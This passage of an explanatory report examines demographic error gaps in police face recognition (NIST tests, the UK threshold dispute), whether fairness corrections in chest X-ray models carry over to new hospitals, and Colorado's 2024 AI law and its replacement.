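The same threshold can also give groups different false match rates, because pairs of strangers score higher in some groups than in others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that this happens even with good photographs, and that one possible cause is having too few faces from the higher-scoring groups in the training data. Missed matches depend more on the photograph, such as whether the camera under-exposed dark skin. Researchers have tried group-specific thresholds in other kinds of system, but NIST's *Context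 and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out that a face recognition system usually can't adjust to the person in the probe photo.

### A search in a gallery of one million

Suppose a police force searches a gallery of one million photographs, 800,000 of people in group A and 200,000 of people in group B. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that false matches occur only within a group and that each comparison is independent of the others. If f is the chance that two strangers match and n is the number of gallery photographs from the group, then the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one wrong person is:

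1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The force runs 1,000 searches for each group. In each set, 100 of the people searched for are in the gallery, and the software finds 99 of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false match per comparison (f) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance of a false match per search | 7.7% | 18.1% |
| False leads from the 900 people not in the gallery | 69 | 163 |
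| Correct leads from the 100 people in it | 99 | 99 |
| Share of leads that are false | 41% | 62% |

Even at a false match rate of one in a million, most of the leads in group B are to the wrong person. The gap in false matches between the groups is tenfold per comparison but only about 2.4-fold per search, because the gallery holds fewer photographs of group B. With 500,000 photographs of each group, the chance of a false match per search would be 39.3% for group B and 4.9% for the other group, a gap of about eightfold.

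Now suppose the force raises the threshold until false matches are ten times rarer in both groups, and the software then finds 90 of the 100 people instead of 99. False leads fall to 7 in group A and 18 in group B, and the share of leads that are false drops to about 7% and 17%. The force also loses nine correct leads in each group. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how harmful it is to miss an offender and how well the police check their leads.

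Some police forces set no threshold and have the software return a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. If the person sought is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, whatever the person's demographic group. Grother and colleagues note that group gaps in the false positive rate then no longer matter, and the result depends on the people who review the candidates.

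### What NIST has measured

In their 2019 study, Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the higher-quality photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. False positives were also more common for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

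Several algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern and had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that training data is at least part of the cause, and makes it unlikely that some groups' faces are simply harder to tell apart. Grother and colleagues also found some highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. A face recognition algorithm can therefore be accurate and have equal error rates across groups, whereas in the invented clinic, different base rates made it impossible to equalize every measure at once.

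According to the Federation of American Scientists' account of NIST's results, the best face recognition algorithms' error rate fell by a factor of three in one-to-one matching between 2020 and 2025, and by a factor of five in mugshot searches. In a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, the best search algorithm missed about one correct match in 2,000 and returned a false match in about one search in 300.

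The relative gaps between groups have not closed to the same extent. In March 2025, the most accurate one-to-one algorithm had a false match rate of roughly one in 50 for West African women over 65 and one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a 358-fold difference. Averaged over the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. From one version to the next, the gaps have narrowed substantially in some developers' algorithms and widened in others.

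The extreme ratios deserve some caution because narrow groups contain few people, and mislabelled photographs in one country's records would look like false matches. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation's researchers that the gap between racial groups is about 1.5-fold in practice, but this is one company's claim, unsupported by published data.

In NIST's December 2025 leaderboard explanation, one search algorithm produces false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Another has a 19-fold gap for West African women, and a third keeps every group within three times the Eastern European women's rate. As in the example of the two groups, these gaps depend partly on the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mainly within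 a group, the 200-fold gap corresponds to about 60-fold per comparison, and the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold. The two gaps may therefore reflect nearly the same weakness in telling people apart.

A buyer can thus choose an algorithm with small gaps, but can't assume that the most accurate one has them.

### The threshold dispute in the UK

British police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The search software is made by Cognitec. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test it.

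Researchers photographed 401 volunteers for the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex. The table shows how often the software found people who were in the gallery and how often it returned a false match for people who were not.

| Threshold | Correct matches found, everyone | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
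|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black men was 0.4%. The high rate for Black people came almost entirely from errors on women, which a comparison by ethnicity alone would have missed. The difference between White people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance, but the ratio is less certain because the standard error of the White rate (0.04%) is as large as the rate itself.

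Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but created a gap between racial groups in missed matches. The software then found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people. In an investigation, a missed match benefits a guilty suspect and harms the victim, so the gaps in false positives and missed matches harm different people.

The laboratory also found that who gets wrongly listed can depend more on the mix of people the police search for than on the algorithm's bias. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates when each group supplied the same number of probes. When the researchers weighted the probes to match arrest numbers, Black women made up 9% and White men 29%.

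The Home Office knew about the problem by March 2024, when the first findings arrived, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). It published the test on 4 December 2025. Police documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that their national council ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the decision the next month after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%, and the council's documents described "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

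At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from about 14,000 searches with a potential match to 3,500. But these figures count every search that returned a candidate, even if the candidate was the wrong person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by only seven percentage points, but those photographs were sharp and mostly frontal. A blurred CCTV image of the right person scores lower, so the police must have lost a larger share of their correct leads than the laboratory did. Some of the lost leads must also have been false, since the change was meant to remove those. Forces could have measured how many correct leads they lost by tracing the candidates that disappeared and counting how many led to a confirmed identification. The complaint shows that the police had fewer names to follow up, but without that count, the number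 of offenders they missed is unknown.

The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software at the police's setting returns the true match in more than 99% of searches when the gallery contains one. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. The police gallery is also about 100 times the size of the test gallery, so false positives at any given threshold are probably more common in police searches than in the laboratory's test.

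The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was not told until late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### The replacement and the 2026 inspection

The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new algorithm found every person who was in the gallery and returned no false positives across a range of thresholds. The old software had no threshold at which it did both. Even when the new algorithm's threshold was low enough that 5% of searches gave a false positive, the only statistically significant differences between demographic groups were by age.

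This is good evidence that a better algorithm can ease the trade-off the police faced in 2024, but weaker evidence about daily use. A test on which the algorithm makes no errors is too easy to show how groups will differ on poor images, and gaps between groups in missed matches reappeared at a very strict threshold.

It is also uncertain how much credit the fairness test deserves. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the ministry chose the algorithm in an open competition that considered performance, so it might have bought the same product without the fairness test. An ordinary upgrade of the Cognitec software could also have helped. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes clear gains in Cognitec's later versions on NIST's measures of group differences.

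The Home Office planned to try the new algorithm in operations in early 2026. In November 2026, however, police inspectors reported that the software was still biased and more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found weaknesses in the human checks that the Home Office had relied on to defend the system. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, not evidence, and some acted without enough corroboration. Some users uploaded blurred images or images with several faces.

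The same month, the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology that will cover these concerns (*New inquiry*, 2026).

### Better algorithms and wrongful arrests

Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, though nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches by March 2026, mostly of Black people.

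The Federation argues that better algorithms alone will not prevent such arrests, and the cases it cites support this. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault based on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, without corroborating evidence. He spent 17 months in jail. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for a carjacking, although the suspect in the footage was not. In both cases the software made an error, but an ordinary check of the evidence should have stopped the arrest.

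The Federation believes that adding a human reviewer is not enough either. The software is often better than people at comparing faces, and it tends to fail on difficult pairs, which people also get wrong. A reviewer who looks at the same two faces therefore adds less protection than an officer who checks where the suspect was that day. The Federation recommends strict rules on when police may search, which images they may use and what they may do with the result.

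The reply is that officers have fewer false matches to catch when the algorithm makes fewer, which is surely right, though incomplete. Grother and colleagues expect the most accurate algorithms, which make far fewer errors, to have smaller group differences as well. The Federation accepts that a twofold gap between groups hardly matters if errors occur once in a billion searches. The inspectors found that human checks in Britain were unreliable, which strengthens the case for accuracy.

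But surveillance images are far below that level. When NIST's best mugshot algorithm had to match kiosk photographs against visa pictures, it missed about one correct match in 30, compared with one in 500 for mugshots, and the Federation considers even those conditions relatively favourable. Accurate software also encourages wider use. If errors per search fall to a fifth but a police force runs ten times as many searches, the number of false leads doubles.

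## Whether fair chest X-ray models stay fair in new hospitals

The National Physical Laboratory tested the British police's software on clear photographs, but officers also use it on blurred ones. Hospitals face a similar mismatch when they buy AI that reads chest X-rays. A developer can measure and shrink the gaps in a model's performance between groups of patients at one hospital, then sell the model to another hospital with different scanners, patients and reasons for ordering an X-ray. If the correction works only at the first hospital, the buyer can learn very little from the developer's fairness test.

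Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on this problem in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC, a public collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston, with one model for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starting points. They then tested the models on five other collections: one from Stanford, two from Bethesda in Maryland, one from Alicante in Spain and one from Hanoi in Vietnam.

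Each model made a yes-or-no prediction about an image for one of four labels: fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or nothing abnormal ("no finding"). The demographic attributes were age, sex, race, and sex combined with race.

The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in how often the model missed illness. This miss rate was the false negative rate for the three conditions and the false positive rate for "no finding", because a wrong "yes" to "no finding" labels an ill patient as healthy.

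The researchers measured accuracy mainly with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold that turns scores into decisions, so it can stay high while a model's decisions get much worse.

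### Reading a patient's race from inside a model

A network of this kind converts the image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then turns that list into a disease score. To measure how much demographic information the representation held, Yang and colleagues froze the part of the network that produces it and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age group, sex or race from the representation alone. They took better predictions to mean that the model encoded the attribute more strongly.

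Models trained only to find disease encoded all four attributes, which is not in itself a fault. Enlarged hearts are more common in old age, so a model that measures heart size well will encode some information about age even if it never uses age to predict disease.

Models that encoded more demographic information also tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race in effusion and 0.59 for sex in pneumothorax. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. The researchers interpreted the correlation as a sign that the models were using demographics as a shortcut, although a third factor, such as different base rates across groups, could also produce it.

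### How the corrections work

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all patients, so large groups count for more than small ones. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the images and has a loss of 0.2, while group B supplies 10% and has a loss of 0.6. One change to the model would cut B's loss to 0.4 but raise A's to 0.25.

| Training method | What it minimises | Before the change | After the change |
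|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Average over patients | 0.240 | 0.265 |
| Group reweighting | Average of the two groups' losses | 0.400 | 0.325 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Loss of the worse group | 0.600 | 0.400 |

Ordinary training would not favour the change, but the two corrections would. Group reweighting draws images from the small group more often, so that both groups appear equally often in training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) calculates each group's loss at every step and gives more weight to the group with the highest loss before updating the model. It therefore gives no extra weight to a small group that the model already handles well.

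Adversarial removal works on the representation. The developer attaches a second classifier that tries to predict the patient's group from the list of numbers. At each step this classifier improves its guesses, and the network then adjusts the list to make the disease prediction better and the group prediction worse. The part of the network that produces the list minimises:

disease loss − λ × group loss

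The developer sets λ, which controls how strongly training removes group information. A variant removes this information separately for patients with and without the disease.

### The result in Boston

The corrections worked well on new images from the original collection. In ordinary models for detecting enlarged hearts, false negative rates differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. GroupDRO and adversarial removal closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. Reweighting by group size reduced the gaps only in some cases.

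Fairer models did worse on other measures. In the "no finding" task, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration error between groups, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85 depending on the attribute. As in the invented clinic, some of this is unavoidable when base rates differ. Fairer models also had lower average precision for "no finding" and effusion, meaning a smaller share of their positive answers were right across thresholds. These drawbacks would hardly affect a hospital that only ranks patients, but a doctor who reads the score as a probability would be using a less reliable model.

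### Accuracy carried over and fairness often did not

In every task, models that ranked patients well in Boston also ranked them well elsewhere, but their fairness was much less predictable. The correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in three more. For effusion and age, the correlation was 0.98, so a small gap in Boston strongly predicted a small gap elsewhere, but for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In Amsterdam, the bias of a welfare-fraud model changed direction in live use.

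Yang and colleagues merged the five outside collections for this comparison, so the correlations describe the mixture rather than any single hospital. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the findings on race depend on one outside hospital. Some collections got their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports and others from panels of radiologists, so part of the change in the gaps may come from the labels rather than the models' behaviour.

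Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model without data from the new hospital. They tested the rules in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and demographic attribute, after excluding models whose AUROC was too far below the best. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest measured gap. Among the training methods, adversarial removal of demographic information had the smallest average gaps outside Boston.

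Luck is one likely reason, because the smallest of many measured gaps is usually smaller than the model's true gap, and that luck doesn't carry over to new patients. The paper's p-value for the comparison, about 10⁻⁹³, overstates how certain the result is. A test on 42 combinations can't produce a value that small, so the test probably counted 1,000 random resamples of the same results as separate observations.

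### Splitting the new gap

If L is a group's error rate, the gap at a new hospital is:

L(g₁, new) − L(g₂, new) = [L(g₁, old) − L(g₂, old)] + [L(g₁, new) − L(g₁, old)] − [L(g₂, new) − L(g₂, old)]

In words, the new gap equals the old gap plus the change in group 1's error rate minus the change in group 2's. (The paper writes each change as old minus new and reverses the signs in front, which gives the same total.)

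The paper's example is a "no finding" model trained at Stanford and tested in Boston. At Stanford, the gap in false positive rate between the sexes was −0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the paper reports a new gap of 3.2 points, with women worse off.

If women are group 1, these figures give −0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.0, not the reported 3.2. Rounding could explain the difference only if every figure were at its most favourable limit, which gives 3.15, the lowest value that rounds to 3.2. If men are group 1, the sum is −0.1 + 0.8 − 3.9 = −3.2, so the paper probably subtracts women's rate from men's and leaves out the minus sign in the new gap. Either way, the model had practically no gap to correct at Stanford, and almost all of the gap in Boston arose because the move hurt women more than men.

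The formula is only arithmetic, so it shows which group's errors changed but not why.

### How a fixed threshold can open a gap

An earlier version of the paper, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), links the 3.2 points to a shift in the model's operating point, the balance between missed illness and false alarms that a threshold produces. This can happen without any loss of ranking accuracy, as an invented example shows.

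Suppose that at the old hospital ill men score between 0.70 and 0.90, ill women between 0.50 and 0.70, and healthy people below 0.40. With a threshold of 0.45, the model detects every ill patient, so the fairness gap is zero. The new hospital's scanner produces slightly darker images, and every score drops by 0.15. Ill patients still score higher than healthy ones, so the AUROC remains 1. But ill women now score between 0.35 and 0.55, and if their scores are evenly spread, the model misses half of them and none of the men at the same threshold.

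Thresholds do fail this way in practice. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on one of the Bethesda collections and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. At Stanford, one model's average AUROC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But with its original threshold, the model detected 0.8% of patients with fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4%, and 13.6% of those with enlarged hearts, down from 40.9%. The other model's detection rate for partly collapsed lung rose from 49.5% to 70.0%.

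The direction of the error also varies between studies. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models tested at other institutions more often kept finding ill patients but wrongly flagged many healthy ones. These results pool all patients, so they don't measure gaps between groups, though they explain how such gaps can appear.

In the invented example, the new hospital could fix the problem by lowering its threshold to 0.30. To do this it needs local X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. A small hospital could have enough of them to reset the threshold long before it had enough to tell whether the model was fair. If the model misses 20% of ill men and 23.2% of ill women, a hospital would need about 2,600 ill patients of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

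### Foundation models and demographic encoding

Many newer X-ray systems start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines one called CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without separate disease labels. On 666 images from Stanford, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, with AUROCs of 0.917 to 0.938 on the three main findings, but its rate of missed illness varied more between demographic groups than theirs did.

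In the Alicante collection, the researchers examined 48 findings on which CheXzero had an AUROC of at least 0.7. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 exceeded 20 points for 45. The most extreme figures, such as a 100-point age gap for breathing tubes in the neck, are unreliable; that finding appeared in only 163 images. The study confirms that a model can be accurate in a new country and still have large gaps between groups, but its main tests did not include a corrected model, so it does not show whether corrections still work there.

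These models also learn shortcuts unrelated to demographics. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examined six models that, like CheXzero, learn from pairs of images and text. All six did worse on collapsed lungs when the image showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert as treatment, and removing information about race or sex would not fix this.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether encoding causes the gaps. The researchers used the Boston images and nine foundation models, six of them in the main removal tests. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from that attribute, then retrained the disease classifier and measured the drop in AUROC.

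| Attribute | How well the representation revealed it (AUROC) | Average drop in disease AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex very strongly but hardly relied on it. Disease AUROC differed by an average of 0.069 between the best- and worst-served racial groups, far more than it changed when race was removed. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered accuracy by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps between sexes or age groups. Kim and colleagues found that the gaps between racial groups followed differences in base rates instead.

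This weakens Yang and colleagues' explanation for their correlation, but it doesn't overturn their advice on choosing a model. Kim and colleagues measured gaps in AUROC, not in missed illness, and studied only one hospital. Their method also removed only linear information, so a more flexible classifier could still identify sex (AUROC 0.97) and race (AUROC 0.91) from what remained.

### When removing group information makes gaps larger

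Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that complete removal is the wrong aim. If the representation looks the same in both groups, the model must flag equal shares of them. When base rates differ, this forces errors. If π is a group's base rate and e its overall error rate, then:

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

With the hypothetical clinic's base rates of 40% and 10%, the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 30 percentage points, however good the model was. An alternative is to make the representation look the same across groups only among patients with the same true condition. This equalises the groups' false positive and false negative rates but lets the share of patients flagged differ.

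Parikh and colleagues compared both aims on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks. The table shows results for three of the tabular datasets. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the gap in error rates between groups.

| Data set | Ordinary training | All group information removed | Removed within each true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes) | 0.89, gap 0.28 | 0.79, gap 0.40 | 0.86, gap 0.08 |
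| Dutch census | 0.90, gap 0.05 | 0.71, gap 0.31 | 0.89, gap 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85, gap 0.20 | 0.67, gap 0.28 | 0.85, gap 0.28 |

Complete removal widened the gap in all three and greatly reduced accuracy. Removal within each outcome reduced accuracy much less, but did not help on the crime data. It can also produce equality by making predictions worse for the group that the model served best.

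If a new hospital differs only in the groups' base rates, a representation that is aligned across groups within each outcome stays aligned, but one that is aligned only overall does not. Adversarial removal of group information within each outcome should therefore transfer better than plain adversarial removal. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, however, plain adversarial removal had the smallest fairness gaps outside Boston.

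Parikh and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that most common methods don't remove the information completely, and that partial removal may simply make the model rely less on shortcuts. Hospitals also differ in ways other than base rates. Yang and colleagues found that the images differed between collections, and that some large gaps remained in Boston even after they balanced the test set for base rates.

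In an earlier paper, *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved that fair representation learning has fundamental limits when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Any advantage must come from a difference between the training and test conditions, and it depends on which bias the training data contained.

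### A single theory of unfairness, shortcuts and shift

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, treats unfairness, shortcuts and changes in the mix of patients as versions of one problem. The theory defines a model's bias as:

B = I(Ŷ; A | Y)

This quantity, B, is called conditional mutual information, and it measures how much an attribute A reveals about the model's answer Ŷ to someone who already knows the true answer Y. B measures unequal error rates if A is race, a shortcut if A is the presence of a chest drain, and sensitivity to a change of hospital if A is the hospital. This helps explain why a method such as GroupDRO can be useful against both shortcuts and unfairness.

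Mehta also gives a formula for converting the strength of a shortcut into an equivalent imbalance in the data:

r ≈ (1 + α) / (1 − α) × P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)

Here α is the share of ill patients with the attribute minus the share of healthy patients with it, and r is the ratio of ill to healthy among patients who have it. Suppose there are equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, and 70% of the ill and 30% of the healthy have a drain. Then α is 0.4, and both the formula and a direct count give an r of 2.3. If the shares are 50% and 10%, α is still 0.4 and the formula still gives 2.3, but the true ratio is 5. The formula is exact only when the two shares add to 100%.

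The theory has a bigger problem in its main theorem, which states that if a model has nearly equal bias in two settings with enough overlap, its accuracy for the worst-off group will also be nearly equal. But a model could be right for every patient at one hospital and for 70% at another, with its errors spread evenly across groups. Its bias would be zero at both hospitals, while the worst-off group's accuracy would differ by 30 percentage points.

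Mehta's predictions came within one percentage point of the results for six pairs of problems, none of them medical. The definition gives researchers useful shared terms, but a hospital can't use it to determine whether a fair model will stay fair, because B depends on the data as well as the model.

### Synthetic training images

Another approach is to generate X-rays of patients the real data under-represents. Diffusion models can do this by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until an image matches a description. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained on Stanford images and tested on one of the Bethesda collections. Synthetic images raised the average AUROC on the Bethesda images by 5.2% and reduced the gap between the sexes by 44.6%. The Bethesda images had no race labels,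 so the researchers could measure the improvement in the racial gap only on the Stanford images.

In a larger test, reported in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) generated 565,154 synthetic X-rays with a more even mix of sexes and racial groups. They trained a classifier on these images, then continued its training on about 66,000 real X-rays from Boston. The comparison model was trained only on the real X-rays. The table shows, for sex and for age, the gap in missed illness between the best- and worst-served groups.

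| Test images | AUROC, real only | AUROC, synthetic then real | Gap, real only | Gap, synthetic then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.772 | 0.798 | 61.4 points | 51.9 points |
| Stanford | 0.700 | 0.732 | 43.4 points | 34.6 points |
| Bethesda | 0.661 | 0.726 | 34.9 points | 26.9 points |
| Alicante | 0.721 | 0.781 | 60.3 points | 49.0 points |

Accuracy improved and the gap in missed illness narrowed at all three outside sites in the table. This is a better result than Tan and colleagues got by adding real intensive-care records from other hospitals. In a fourth outside collection, from Hanoi, the AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.683, but the researchers did not measure gaps because most records lacked the patient's age or sex. The three narrower gaps weaken the pessimistic reading of the 2024 experiment, since at least one intervention worked at new hospitals. But whether a model stays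 fair depends partly on the measure. At Alicante, the gap in AUROC between groups rose from 0.295 to 0.315, although the uncertainty ranges overlap, and in Boston the AUROC gap by sex and race stayed at 0.149.

The balanced mix of patients may not be what narrowed the gaps in missed illness. The synthetic images also gave the classifier more than eight times as much extra training data, and none of the four training strategies used an equally large set with the original mix. The researchers also kept only images from which other software could identify the intended sex, race and approximate age, so the gaps narrowed even though the training data carried strong demographic signals. Low encoding of demographic information may be a useful sign when choosing between models, but there are apparently other ways to narrow the gaps.

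Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, also report better accuracy and smaller gaps. As they raised the synthetic share of one model's training data from none to all, its gap between racial groups fell from 0.062 to 0.010. Calibration also improved in most cases, but they report it only for all patients together, so it is unclear whether calibration gaps between groups shrank. Their real training data came from the same three collections as their real test images, so the study provides little evidence about how the models would perform in new hospitals.

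## Colorado's AI law and the cost of bias correction in accuracy

In the Boston X-ray experiment, corrections closed large gaps between groups of patients, but models with smaller gaps tended to give less trustworthy probabilities. A hospital can decide for itself whether to accept that trade-off, but the question becomes political when a law pushes companies towards such corrections. The main American dispute about this concerned a 2024 Colorado law, which the federal government argued could make AI models give false answers. Colorado replaced the law before putting it into practice, so nobody knows how companies would have complied, but researchers have tested the kinds of correction they could have used.

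### What the 2024 law asked for

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as age, race, sex or disability. Differential treatment means handling people differently because of the characteristic, while differential impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule has worse results for one group.

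Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. Their other duties differed:

- Developers had to give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations, and an account of how they had evaluated its performance and reduced the risk of discrimination. If they learned that a system in use had probably caused discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and every known deployer.
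- Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, judged against NIST's framework or a comparable standard. They also had to assess each system's impact every year and check annually that it was not discriminating.
- When a decision went against someone, the deployer had to give the main reasons and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal.

A company that followed these rules gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The law combined fairness testing, explanation and risk management, but its duties did not specify a fairness measure, a maximum gap or a minimum accuracy.

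### Replaced before it started

Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it, according to the National Law Review. The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, but by April the start date had moved to 30 June, LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) reports. On 9 April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on constitutional grounds. The company argued that the law forced developers to give up objective truth-seeking in favour of the state's views, according to the summary of the complaint in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

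Governor Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it narrower than the 2024 law, which Colorado never implemented.

The Colorado General Assembly's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme, the impact assessment and the annual check for discrimination. Developers must still document a system's limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use such a system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain its role. The person can then have false personal data corrected and, as far as is commercially reasonable, ask for a review by someone trained for it who does not simply defer to the system. Companies remain liable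 under existing discrimination law.

Of these duties, the right to correct data bears most directly on data quality. A supporter quoted in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* said that people deserve "an opportunity to correct mistakes". But the right covers facts, not predictions or scores, and only people who receive a bad result and complain will use it. A refused borrower may find a wrong income figure, but nobody will report an error that got them a loan. Even many individual corrections may not reveal that a model fails for a whole group, which the annual check in the 2024 law could have revealed.

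The new law also exempts most uses by hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health-privacy law, as well as medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration. A Colorado hospital that used a score like the one Obermeyer and colleagues audited would have to give its patients little more than a general notice.

The attorney general, who must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, published a draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the draft go beyond the statute, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general's only promise had been to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules.

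### The objection about false results

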